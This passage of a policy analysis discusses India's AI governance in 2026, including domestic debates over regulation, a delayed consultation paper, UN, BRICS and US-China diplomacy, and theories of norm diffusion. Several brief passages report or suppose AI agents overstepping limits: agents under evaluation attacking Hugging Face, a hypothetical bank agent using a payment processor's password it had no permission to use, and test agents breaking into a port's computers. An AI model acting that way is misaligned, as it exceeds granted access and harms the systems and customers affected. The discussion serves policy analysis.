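By September, people in the industry were openly disagreeing about how much of this should be compulsory. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that frontier AI needed "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay a release. He thought industry bodies could agree on benchmarks but could not hold their own members to account, and that lower-risk applications could stay under voluntary standards.

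Padmanabhuni is a testing specialist, so compulsory tests would presumably benefit his business, but his argument about accountability is still sound. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to interpret a doubtful result favourably, and an association funded by such companies would find it hard to stop a release.

Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, wanted binding rules for the use of AI in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services, while rules on the models themselves remained voluntary. India was "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", he said, and a blanket law could burden start-ups that build on them. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory began training frontier models, or if an AI system used in India caused systemic harm.

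Mangalwedhe's plan suits India's existing powers, because the RBI can inspect a lender in Mumbai much more easily than a laboratory in San Francisco. The plan would also have helped the woman refused a loan in the earlier example, because the lender would have been legally required to test its model for bias.

It would do little about the incidents that changed the government's mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so rules for Indian hospitals and lenders would not have applied to them. A criminal using a Mythos-like model against an Indian power company would not be a regulated deployer either. Waiting for systemic harm before imposing duties on developers would keep the regulatory burden lighter, but the duties would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

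If Padmanabhuni's regulator delayed a model's release in India, attackers in other countries could still use the model against Indian targets, while Indian defenders went without it. The power to demand test results and early access would be more useful than the power to block a release, at least for cybersecurity. Kulkarni asked in August whether governments should license access to the most powerful systems instead of leaving it to the market. She concluded that India had to be able to assess such models for itself.

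Both men saw a need for better testing. Padmanabhuni wanted tests that reflected Indian languages, accents, castes, religions and income groups, because a foreign model can be biased in ways its developer never checked. Mangalwedhe considered the ability to test systems independently more urgent than another set of principles.

The debate widened after 29 September, when President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Indian industry experts advised against copying it, according to *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), a Press Trust of India report in Deccan Chronicle. They wanted a framework suited to India's languages, the size of its population and an industry that mostly builds applications. They also called for a commitment involving all interested groups to deal with risks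 such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

Their reasons are strongest for applications. A pact between a president and the largest American developers is unlikely to deal with a health chatbot that misunderstands Odia. For cyberattacks, India's needs are close to those of the United States, but the companies would have to agree to an Indian copy of the American pact. Many of the same developers signed India's commitments on usage data and language tests in February, which suggests that they would at least discuss giving Indian testers early access.

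### What remains undecided

The government has not yet decided the main features of a law. Suppose an Indian bank uses an AI agent, built by a local start-up on a foreign model, to match incoming payments with customers' accounts. When the agent cannot finish a task, it finds a password belonging to a payment processor and uses it to enter the processor's system, and thousands of transfers fail.

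Parliament could regulate AI by its use or by the abilities of the underlying model. A law on sensitive uses would apply to a bank's AI agent that handles payments. A law on frontier models would apply to the foreign developer of the agent's underlying model, however the bank used the model. India could combine the two, but it would then need a definition of "frontier" that did not become obsolete every few months.

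The RBI would question the bank, and CERT-In would expect a report of the incident. Neither has a general power to investigate how the developer trained its model. The government could create a new regulator to do this, or give the job to MeitY, which also promotes the AI industry.

The bank could test the agent with its own payment systems, and the developer could test whether the model tends to take passwords it has no permission to use. A law would have to assign each duty and specify who checks the results. The safety institute is the obvious candidate to check them, but in October the government had still not formally established it.

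**Liability.** The customers could blame the bank, the start-up or the foreign developer. The "graded" liability in the 2025 guidelines leaves open who must prove what. An agent makes liability harder to assign, since it may have used the password without any of the three companies telling it to.

**Foreign developers.** India already has trouble enforcing rules against online services based abroad. At the July event where he discussed an AI law, Krishnan said that many providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, did not register in India and served Indians from elsewhere. An AI law could require foreign developers to appoint a legal representative in India. It could also regulate their Indian customers, for example by allowing banks to use only models whose developers have supplied specified test results. That would be easier to enforce, because the RBI already supervises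 banks, but it would not cover a model that no regulated Indian company used.

### The missed deadline

The consultation paper was due by about 8 November. MeitY had still not released it by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation for the delay. No other outlet appears to have reported that explanation.

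Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. Encryption matters to Indian regulators because banks use it to protect their communications. The RBI had already set up an expert committee on protecting the financial system from future quantum computers, which could break common encryption methods.

MeitY has a reasonable case for a short delay. If officials wrote their questions in October, they may have left out a danger that became prominent afterwards, and the public would be commenting on an outdated paper. But a consultation paper does not commit the government to anything, and MeitY could publish its current questions and add others later.

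The most important questions also depend little on what the latest model can do. India needs to decide who can demand a developer's test results, who must report a serious incident and which body will investigate it. In November 2025, Ravindran's committee recommended against a separate law because the risks did not seem to require one. A year later, MeitY was postponing a consultation because the technology had changed so much. If the government treats rapid progress as a reason to wait, it may not find a better time to begin.

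## India between Washington, Beijing and the United Nations in 2026

While MeitY worked on its consultation paper, Indian officials differed on who should write international AI rules. In July, a minister told a UN meeting in Geneva that the discussion belonged at the United Nations. On 7 October, Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission objected to the United States and China making safety rules by themselves. On 23 October, Vaishnaw proposed that the three or four leading AI countries agree on how to evaluate the technology. Throughout the year, India also chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

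### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states that also involves companies, researchers and civil society, first met in July 2026. It followed the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. General Assembly Resolution 79/325 created both the Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is meant to give governments evidence about the risks, opportunities and social effects of AI, according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance* (2026), a commentary by Konstantinos Komaitis. Governments can then discuss that evidence in the Dialogue. Neither body can pass laws or order a company to hand over a model.

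The panel could be useful to India because it can report to every government at once. India is outside the international network of safety institutes and sees only what the network's members choose to share. Komaitis also hopes the panel will propose safety frameworks and criteria for benchmarks that work across borders. But the panel reviews evidence that others produce, and most of the evidence on frontier models comes from their developers and the few institutes with access to them. India's best contribution would probably be test results in its own languages, which those institutes mostly lack.

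Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, addressed the Dialogue on 7 July. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he insisted on the UN as the venue because it was the world's foremost place for building consensus. He said AI governance had to preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He argued that the Global South had to close its capacity gaps before it could participate meaningfully in governing AI.

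The argument about capacity is partly right. A government without specialists can attend every session and still be unable to tell whether a developer's safety claims are sound. But closing the gaps will take years, and the minister also warned against letting technology outrun diplomacy. If developing countries won't agree to rules until they have that capacity, others may write the rules in the meantime. They could instead ask for capacity and rules together, for example by requiring developers to give the same test results to every government that buys their models.

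The minister called the Dialogue a "deciding forum", which overstates what it can do. IANS does not report any new Indian offer of money, training or computing power to go with the speech. Even a small offer would have made the request more credible. By February, the national computing facility had more than 38,000 GPUs. If India lent 1% of them to researchers in poorer countries for a year, they would get:

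380 GPUs × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.3 million GPU hours

At the facility's price of 65 rupees an hour, that would be worth about Rs 21.6 crore. This is slightly more than India has budgeted for Safe and Trusted AI over five years, but a tiny part of its computing budget.

The speech is also hard to reconcile with the New Delhi Declaration, the voluntary text India had negotiated five months earlier. The minister said the AI Impact Summit had reflected the principles he listed, but the words "human rights" do not appear in its declaration. Komaitis found it striking that the declaration also omits the scientific panel and the Geneva meeting, which the UN had designed as its main venues for AI governance. He took this as a sign that initiatives were developing in isolation from one another.

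India left the UN out of the summit text that about 90 countries endorsed. It may have done so to keep US support, since Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, but there is no public evidence of such a bargain. India later argued for the UN's role in a speech, which did not commit any country.

### BRICS under India's chairmanship

India's support for the UN matches the position BRICS took in 2025. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July that year, the group's leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, reports that they wanted the UN to lead and supported open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge. D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian chairmanship, reports that they also said all countries, whatever their income, have a right to develop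 AI as well as use it.

The leaders wrote in the summit's main declaration that governance should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries" (quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations*), but they emphasized access. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) quotes Jiang Qingquan, a Chinese researcher on the BRICS economies, who thinks governments must settle how every country can get and use AI before they discuss regulating it. Settling access first makes more sense for a crop-advice system than for a model that can break into banks, because wider access to such a model is part of the danger.

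India, then the incoming BRICS chair, first chaired a BRICS discussion of AI governance in September 2025, when foreign ministers met in New York during the UN General Assembly. The ministers called for AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation by developing countries, and said AI should serve "for good and for all", according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). The same words had appeared in the heading of the AI paragraph that G20 leaders approved in New Delhi in 2023. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa had all accepted that text, so the phrase was easy to reuse.

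The foreign ministers met again on 14 and 15 May 2026, in New Delhi, with India as full chair. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reports that they stressed AI's economic promise and the need to cooperate to make AI resources more accessible. According to NDTV (2026), they also welcomed India's AI Impact Summit and promised to carry out the 2025 statement. The praise for the summit is weak evidence of support, because it appeared in a document that India issued as chair.

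The most concrete step came in July, when BRICS members meeting in Bengaluru signed an agreement to work together on technical standards. China Daily describes it as the group's first joint attempt to shape international AI standards, which can cover how to measure a model's accuracy or record a failure. National bodies vote on many of these standards, so BRICS countries could have more influence if they agree on a position beforehand. India could use that influence to press for tests in more languages. The agreement's value will depend on whether members send engineers to the standards committees and vote together, which is hard for countries whose companies compete.

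BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September and adopted a declaration. It shares the name "New Delhi Declaration" with the AI summit's February text but is a separate document. According to Zhu (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, their main message on AI was that the technology offers immense opportunities for growth and sustainable development. In the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026), they reaffirmed the UN's central role in the international system and asked for developing countries to have more say. They also praised India for organising more than 400 meetings in 30 cities during its year as chair.

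India therefore kept AI on the group's agenda and hosted the signing of one practical agreement. On the main principles, it mostly kept what Brazil had secured the year before. China, which takes over as chair in 2027, already has its own programme for the same audience. An AI cooperation centre that President Xi Jinping announced in 2024 has trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, one of the centre's experts told China Daily.

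The Chinese state owns the newspaper, so the article is useful mainly as a guide to how Beijing would like BRICS to work. Another researcher it quotes, Jiang Tianjiao, credits China with a complete AI industry and open-source models, and India and Russia with algorithms and talent. In this plan, China supplies the technology that the others use. Since 2018, India has presented itself as the country whose systems the developing world could adopt, so the two governments are competing for much the same role.

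### The channel between the United States and China

Twelve days after the BRICS summit opened, Xi was in Washington for a three-day meeting with President Trump. The two had discussed AI in May and agreed to start official talks, the first of their kind under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda.

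The US and Chinese governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. The governments established a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference is in the name, where the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government writes "AI".

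ChinaTechNews.com's headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Both have a similar purpose, since a direct line helps two rivals find out whether an alarming event is an attack or an accident before one of them retaliates. But neither quoted statement defines an "incident" or specifies how quickly one side must warn the other. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) notes that the summit brought no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese account gave little detail. Some experts still thought the steps were important because working groups could keep problems from escalating.

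Shrivastava raised India's objection at India Mobile Congress on 7 October. He mentioned the meeting between the two leaders and said it was "very important that India, which is one of the leaders of Global South" should be part of the consultation that would lead to regulations. He also wanted other countries included, Business Standard reported.

Neither government had announced any regulations, so his complaint was partly premature. India also benefits if Washington and Beijing can clear up a misunderstanding quickly, and adding participants to a crisis line slows it down. Few governments would want a third country listening while they explained an embarrassing accident.

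He still had reason to worry. To run the channel, officials will have to decide which events count as incidents and what information they need about each. They may then tell their own companies to collect it. Most leading developers are in those two countries, so the officials' definition of an incident could become the usual one before anyone else has commented on it.

India's need for information is more urgent. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese port's computers through a rented server in Mumbai, the two governments could use the channel to establish that nobody had ordered an attack. CERT-In would have to secure the server and check whether the agents had also entered Indian systems, but it might not learn of the break-in until one of the governments or the company chose to tell it. India could ask for a duty to notify affected countries without asking for a seat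 in the dialogue. That request would be smaller than Shrivastava's and harder to refuse.

### Vaishnaw's proposal of 23 October

At the NDTV World Summit, Vaishnaw instead wanted the three or four countries with the highest-ranked AI sectors to agree on common principles for evaluating AI, according to EconoTimes. He added that human oversight should cover AI systems and the ways people use them. In the same speech, he said AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)).

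EconoTimes does not name the countries he had in mind. If he was referring to the Stanford ranking he had cited to Parliament in February, which put India third, his small group would include India along with the United States and China. If he meant the countries that build the most capable models, India would probably not be among them.

Vaishnaw, in his proposal, and Shrivastava, in his objection, both wanted India to help set the terms. Both work on AI policy for MeitY, where Shrivastava is a joint secretary as well as the mission's chief operating officer. They differ over the role of other countries. Shrivastava spoke for the Global South and asked for other countries to join the consultation, whereas a group of three or four would leave out nearly all of them. Vaishnaw's plan is even harder to reconcile with Kirti Vardhan Singh's argument in Geneva that the UN is the necessary venue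 because all countries belong to it.

The positions could fit together if the small group only prepared a draft, which the UN panel could then review and the Dialogue could discuss. American, Chinese and Indian specialists might agree, for example, that testers should examine a model with its safeguards removed, record how hard they tried to bring out its abilities and repeat important tests in several languages. Evaluation principles are also narrower than regulations, since two governments can measure a danger the same way and still disagree about how much of it to allow. However, Vaishnaw is not reported to have described any later UN stage, and without one, countries outside the group, such as Kenya, would have little reason to prefer rules made by three countries to rules made by two.

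A new group also faces a practical objection, because the international network of safety institutes already works on evaluation methods, though without India or China. The new group would have the advantage of including China, whose open-weight models are used worldwide. But the United States already has a dialogue with China and a place in the network, so it would gain little from a third arrangement unless India contributed something. India would be proposing to help write testing principles before it had formally set up its own testing institute.

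A high rank for a country's AI sector is also a poor qualification for this work, because a country can have plenty of engineers and start-ups but no team that has ever tested a frontier model. India would have a better claim to a seat if it could present a few well-designed evaluations of its own, such as a test of how much a model helps fraudsters who work in Indian languages.

### What it would cost India to choose a side

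India's ties to the United States are strongest where it needs technology. The national computing facility uses chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the leading American developers sell their models in India. At the February summit, Kratsios offered loans and technical help to countries that buy American AI systems. India could use closer ties to ask for earlier access to new models, which its banks and power companies need in order to find weaknesses before attackers do.

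The June export controls on two Anthropic models showed that good relations with Washington do not guarantee access to American models. An Indian bank would benefit more from a written promise of notice before any cut-off, or of continued access for defensive work, than from a general statement of partnership.

Closer alignment with Washington could also limit what India says elsewhere. The American government rejects global governance of AI, while India has repeatedly backed a central role for the UN, in Geneva and through BRICS. India has managed this difference so far by saying different things in different forums. That would be harder if a UN proposal came to a vote and Washington asked its partners to oppose it.

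Moving closer to China would bring different benefits and risks. Chinese developers release many capable models with open weights, and the BRICS leaders also support open-source AI. Once an Indian hospital has downloaded such a model, no foreign government can switch it off. But the hospital still depends on the developer for the next version, and someone has to check the current one for hidden weaknesses. India would also risk losing American goodwill, and possibly chips, if it relied heavily on systems that Washington treats as belonging to an adversary.

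India's standing with developing countries may depend more on what it can give them than on which side it takes. Asia Times, in its coverage of Chinese state media and commentators, reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. A partnership can mean anything from a shared laboratory to a signed document, but the number is close to the 25 endorsers India had found for its charter on access to AI by the end of April. An African government that needs a cheap medical model and engineers to install it can get both from China and still vote with India at the UN.

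India currently buys AI from both the United States and China without committing to either. This avoids the worst effects of depending on one supplier but requires more expertise at home. A bank that uses an American model daily and keeps a Chinese one in reserve has to test both, and retest them after every update. If India cannot do this testing itself, it will have to trust American assessments of Chinese models and Chinese assessments of American ones. A functioning safety institute would therefore help India's diplomacy as well as its consumers.

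### Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

The G20, whose rules India knows well, offers it another forum. Trump is due to host the group's leaders in Florida in December 2026, and Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

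India has already accepted much of this in principle. Kirti Vardhan Singh asked for human oversight in Geneva, Vaishnaw did the same in October, and one of the seven principles in India's own guidelines is that humans should keep final control as far as possible. Unlike the channel between Washington and Beijing, the section on disclosure could also give other governments a reason to tell India about incidents that affect Indian systems.

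Any compact issued in the G20's name would need American and Chinese consent, as India's G20 text did in 2023. India secured that consent by using soft verbs such as "endeavour". Britain could do the same, or seek a stronger text with a smaller group of willing countries.

Parts of a stronger text would be difficult for India too. It could easily promise to keep humans in control, since it has no frontier developer to restrain. Independent checks, however, would require a body with trained staff and the right to examine the systems it checks. Disclosure would require a body to receive reports, and the national incident database that Ravindran's committee proposed in 2025 was to rely on organisations reporting their failures voluntarily.

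## Can large democracies shape global norms on AI?

India's requests for a part in writing AI rules depend on a general argument about what a populous democracy can achieve without a leading AI developer. Indian commentators have defended parts of it, and together their views supply five premises:

- Global norms on AI are still unsettled. An October 2026 opinion article in Hindustan Times warned that if India left others to define AI safety, it would "inherit their answers".
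- A huge number of users gives a country bargaining power. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argues that no global AI company can afford to ignore a market as large as India's.
- A democracy in the Global South has a legitimacy that richer states lack. Sahiba thought an Indian safety institute could be a bridge between developed and developing countries, as did some of the people Chaudhuri consulted.
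- Hosting forums lets a country set the agenda. Yadav thinks the February 2026 summit made India an obvious host for countries that want fair access to powerful AI.
- Technical competence turns attention into lasting influence. Sahiba thought other nations might follow India's practices if its institute had good funding and leading researchers.

Yadav, Sahiba and Chaudhuri write much more about the Global South than about democracy. Democracy strengthens the argument because a government that answers to voters and courts can claim that the people affected by its AI policy had some say in it. Pattanaik (2026) comes closest to the democratic version of the argument in *From Guidelines to Law*, where he calls for India's AI law to hold the state to the same standard as business.

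### How a norm takes hold

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and describes a life cycle with three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct, persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. If enough governments do so, others copy them in a "norm cascade" because they want to conform, look legitimate or think well of themselves. Many norms never reach this second stage. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

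Finnemore and Sikkink find that norm cascades rarely start before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, roughly a third of the total at the time. About 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it in May 1997, and 124 joined the treaty that December.

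The history of women's suffrage is somewhat encouraging for India. New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them a great power, were the first countries to adopt it, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has the support of 90 countries, well over a third of the UN's 193 members (about 64). But the one-third threshold applies to states that adopt a standard of behaviour, and the declaration contains hardly any such standards. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for governments that feel obliged to justify themselves. The United States, for example, showed that it recognised the emerging norm against land mines when it explained why it still needed them in South Korea. The declaration commits governments to so little that none of them has to explain itself.

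Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm would fall short of its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the ban on land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used mines was not. For a norm on testing frontier models before release, the critical states are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. India is critical to other norms, such as those on which languages companies test and how they protect users. Without India, a norm on multilingual testing would miss a large share of the people it was meant to protect.

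In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, Acharya (2011) studies how weaker states respond to powerful ones. He uses the term "norm subsidiarity" for local actors creating rules to protect their autonomy from domination, neglect or abuse by stronger outsiders. His main case is the 1955 Bandung conference, where India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, led a group of Asian and African leaders in opposing Cold War alliances such as the South East Asia Treaty Organization. Weaker states can also rework a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs, which scholars call "localization".

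Both ideas describe India's AI diplomacy fairly well. India localized the summit series by shifting its focus from frontier safety to impact and access. Its defence of national sovereignty resembles the position Asian and African states took at Bandung in 1955. Such norms can protect a country from rules it had no part in writing, but they won't make an American company test its chatbot in an Indian language such as Odia.

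### Why market size worked for the EU

A large market can change what companies do abroad without any foreign government agreeing to it. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave that name to the EU's ability to turn its own regulations into global ones. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, lists the conditions:

- a large domestic market;
- regulators with the capacity to enforce rules;
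- a willingness to make strict rules;
- targets that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, unlike capital;
- products or practices that companies cannot cheaply vary from one market to another.

When these conditions hold, a company that wants European customers finds it easiest to follow the EU rule everywhere. Bradford calls this the "de facto" effect, and one of her examples is the privacy settings that Americans use on Facebook. A "de jure" effect can follow when companies that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on domestic competitors.

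India has a large market, and its users cannot move. But Bradford is clear that market size alone does not explain a country's regulatory influence. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose India passes a law to ban any health chatbot that fails safety tests in its main languages. A foreign company would compare three amounts:

- G, the cost of fixing its model for every market;
- S, the cost of building a separate model for India;
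- q × P, the chance that India enforces the ban, multiplied by the profit the company would lose there.

A company will fix its AI model everywhere to comply with an Indian law if that costs less than making a separate version for India and less than the loss it expects from ignoring the law. Suppose a global fix costs $8 million, a separate Indian version costs $20 million, and the company would lose $50 million if India enforced the law. If enforcement is certain, the company fixes the model for everyone, and Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka and Malaysia get the safer version too. If the company thinks the chance of enforcement is only one in ten, its expected loss falls to $5 million and ignoring the law is cheaper, even though the Indian market is the same size.

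India does not yet have such a law. Its binding AI rules cover synthetic content and are unlikely to spread in the same way, because platforms can often apply them by location. For example, a platform can label AI-generated videos only for viewers in India. Training a different frontier model for each country would be expensive, so a rule about the model itself is more likely to change the product worldwide.

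India's bargaining power can also look greater than it is when judged by the number of users. Yadav cites a report that found 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States, but he gives no figure for what they pay. A company deciding whether to leave India would care about lost revenue and future customers, and someone who uses a free chatbot every day may contribute little to either.

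*The door is open* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article, argues that Indian legislation could set an example for other emerging economies. India would not have to write the law with other countries in mind. Bradford thinks the EU's influence abroad was largely an accidental result of building its internal market. For now, India may adopt more rules from other countries than they adopt from India. Pattanaik wants it to borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, learn from Europe's mistakes and build on India's own digital systems.

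### What other countries built with Indian technology

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is the best test of India's influence so far, because there is evidence of what governments did after they praised it. The change in what governments say is easy to find. In *Digital Public Infrastructure*, Deshmukh and Diepeveen (2025) write that the concept has gained significant traction since India made it a priority of its 2023 G20 presidency, but they consider its definition and achievements uncertain. Matthan, an Indian lawyer who helped promote DPI abroad, writes in *Taking Stock* (January 2025) that it also became a priority in the UN's Global Digital Compact. The Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) announced principles for deploying DPI in other countries.

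Counts of adoption differ because they measure different things:

- **Agreements.** India had signed memoranda or agreements on DPI with 24 countries by February 2026, according to IANS's *India Stack Global to facilitate DPI adoption by partner nations*.
- **Pilots.** A foreign ministry official said in July 2026 that 25 countries were trying out parts of India's system (Open Source For You's *MeitY, MEA Drive Global Rollout As 25 Nations Pilot India’s DPI*).
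- **Payments.** The Indian payment system UPI was live in more than eight countries in February 2026, including Singapore, France and the United Arab Emirates, according to New India Abroad's *UPI now live in over 8 countries*.
- **Identity systems.** MOSIP (2025), which develops an open-source identity platform in Bengaluru, counts 14 national rollouts, seven completed pilots and eight in progress. It puts the number of people registered on systems that use its platform at more than 161 million.

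Agreements are the weakest evidence. At least a dozen countries had signed one by the end of India's G20 presidency, but Matthan admits that he and his colleagues were too quick to congratulate themselves. He writes that a promise to consider a system is hardly a sign of success. The pilot figure is also hard to interpret because the examples include links with existing identity systems in Singapore and Australia. Those governments are connecting to Indian technology, which is a smaller step than rebuilding their own systems around it.

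The same distinction applies to payments. Nepal's largest payment network, Fonepay, connected to UPI for merchant payments in March 2024 and for personal transfers in June 2026. The link helps Nepalis working in India send money home, but Nepal kept its own network.

MOSIP provides much stronger evidence, because governments have moved citizens' records onto its software. Uganda transferred 20 million records, and the Philippines has registered over 90% of its residents. Morocco, the first country to use the platform, has delivered social support to 26 million people through it, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP Connect 2026 targets sustainability, practical use cases for digital ID* (2026).

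It is less clear how much credit Indian diplomacy deserves. Morocco adopted MOSIP about eight years ago, well before India's G20 presidency. The Gates Foundation helped pay for the platform's development. A university team in Bengaluru and a foreign charity had therefore found users for Indian technology before the government made DPI a theme of its diplomacy. The presidency may have attracted more users, but the total does not show how many.

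Matthan lists other projects that went live as the campaign sped up, including a health identity system in Zambia that covers 400 facilities and a distribution scheme for bed nets in Liberia that has reached 7 million people. He does not establish that either country would have chosen differently without India. He explains that deployment is slow because a government has to decide which department is in charge, design a system, hire contractors and connect the result to its old records. His group therefore offered ready-made components through the cloud, which small countries can combine without a large technical staff.

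The results have been uneven across three of India's neighbours. The Atlantic Council's *How Nepal, Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh are deciding*, published in August 2026, found that Nepal had not yet chosen the technology for its identity system. Nepal could use MOSIP, buy from a Chinese supplier or build its own open-source system.

Sri Lanka has an Indian grant of about $35 million for an identity project that uses MOSIP, but the bids came in at more than twice that amount. The government put the project under review, and the first digital IDs will not appear until 2027. The agreement also requires the main contractor to be an Indian company. MOSIP's 14 "national rollouts" include Sri Lanka, even though it is not yet issuing IDs.

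Bangladesh has moved away from the Indian model. In November 2022 it launched Binimoy, a payment platform inspired by India's UPI that cost about $6 million. Companies could choose whether to join, and the largest mobile-money providers never did. The central bank suspended Binimoy in 2025, citing irregularities and breach of contract, and is now building a replacement on Mojaloop, an open-source platform.

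India changed what some countries built and the vocabulary that many more use. Low cost was a large part of the attraction. Aadhaar, India's identity system, cost about $1.2 billion to build and has nearly 1.4 billion people enrolled, or less than a dollar each. Countries that used MOSIP also got working software and training for their staff. So far, India's AI initiatives are mostly declarations and guidance notes. The planned Trusted AI Commons could offer something closer to MOSIP if it provides tests that a health ministry can run.

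### Company reporting under Japan's Hiroshima Process

Japan also has no company to rival the leading American and Chinese developers, but it has had some success in getting them to report on their work. During its G7 presidency in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the common set of questions that the OECD launched in February 2025 about how organisations manage risk and follow the code.

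Twenty organisations in ten countries piloted the OECD's reporting system for the G7 code of conduct on AI (CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to report in the first round. The OECD first published 19 reports (OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) later analysed 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?*.

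This is a change in conduct as well as language, because the organisations answered a shared set of questions in public. It is much harder to tell whether they also changed how they build or test models, because the OECD publishes the reports without checking them. A company could describe a careful testing process that it rarely uses, and readers would not know. Some of the companies had also made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and might have published much of the same information anyway.

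Observatorio Global UDLAP recommends clearer information about auditing, so that readers can tell what a company has done from what it intends to do. It also recommends more structured answers that are easier to compare, and stronger incentives to take part. In mid-2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version of the framework, which it hopes will attract more small and medium-sized firms (OECD (2026)).

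Even an unverified report gives outsiders claims they can dispute. If a company reports that it tests for dangerous cyber abilities before every release, a journalist or former employee can say so if it doesn't. The companies' New Delhi promise on multilingual testing is too vague to dispute.

India could use Japan's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. India already works with the OECD as an equal through GPAI, and the OECD, Japan's communications ministry and the Indian company Infosys were among the hosts of an event on the framework in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, during the week of the summit (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026)). India could propose adding questions about which languages each developer tests, how it tests them and what it found. Answers would still be voluntary, but Indian researchers could check them against the public version of the model.

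### What Brazil did as chair

A G20 host sets the agenda for only a year, so its influence can fade quickly. When Brazil took over the presidency from India, Matthan writes, it soon became clear that Brazil had its own priorities and would not promote digital public infrastructure as eagerly as India had. Supporters of the idea had to find other forums.

When India succeeded Brazil as chair of BRICS, it kept the main principles of the group's July 2025 statement on AI, which reflected Brazil's own position. India had good reason to keep them, because the statement suited its diplomacy and required nothing difficult of BRICS members. For example, China could support wider access to AI without giving up its lead, and Russia could support the UN without opening any laboratory to inspectors.

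There is no public sign that the 2025 statement led any member to change a law or share a model it would otherwise have withheld. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, but they were doing so before the statement. The most practical step since then was the Bengaluru agreement on technical standards.

Taken with India's G20 year, this suggests that hosting gives a country a temporary advantage. To keep it, the host needs either a successor with the same goals or a permanent office to carry on the work. Japan had the OECD to do this. India has offered to host the secretariat of the Trusted AI Commons, which could do a similar job if it gets staff and money.

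### Foreign models and testing capacity

The June 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model, which prompted Yadav's article, are the clearest reason to doubt India's bargaining power. Such an order can cut off Indian customers no matter how much the company values their business.

Yadav wants India to buy from several companies and countries, develop its own models where it has an advantage, such as farming and regional languages, and use its market to press for reliable access. He advises against trying to match the frontier, since India lacks the computing power and has no domestic chip industry to supply it. He also quotes Saket Dandotia, an Indian start-up founder whose business the restriction affected, as warning that diversification "buys time, but it does not buy independence". Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), a column by Nitin Desai, likewise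 calls for a policy framework to keep India from becoming dependent on others.

Yadav's reply is convincing for decisions that companies can make themselves. A developer that wants Indian customers may agree to test its models in more languages or to warn CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, early about a serious flaw, but it cannot offer to ignore an order from its own government. To influence Washington, India would have to use other interests, such as trade or defence cooperation, in addition to its many chatbot users.

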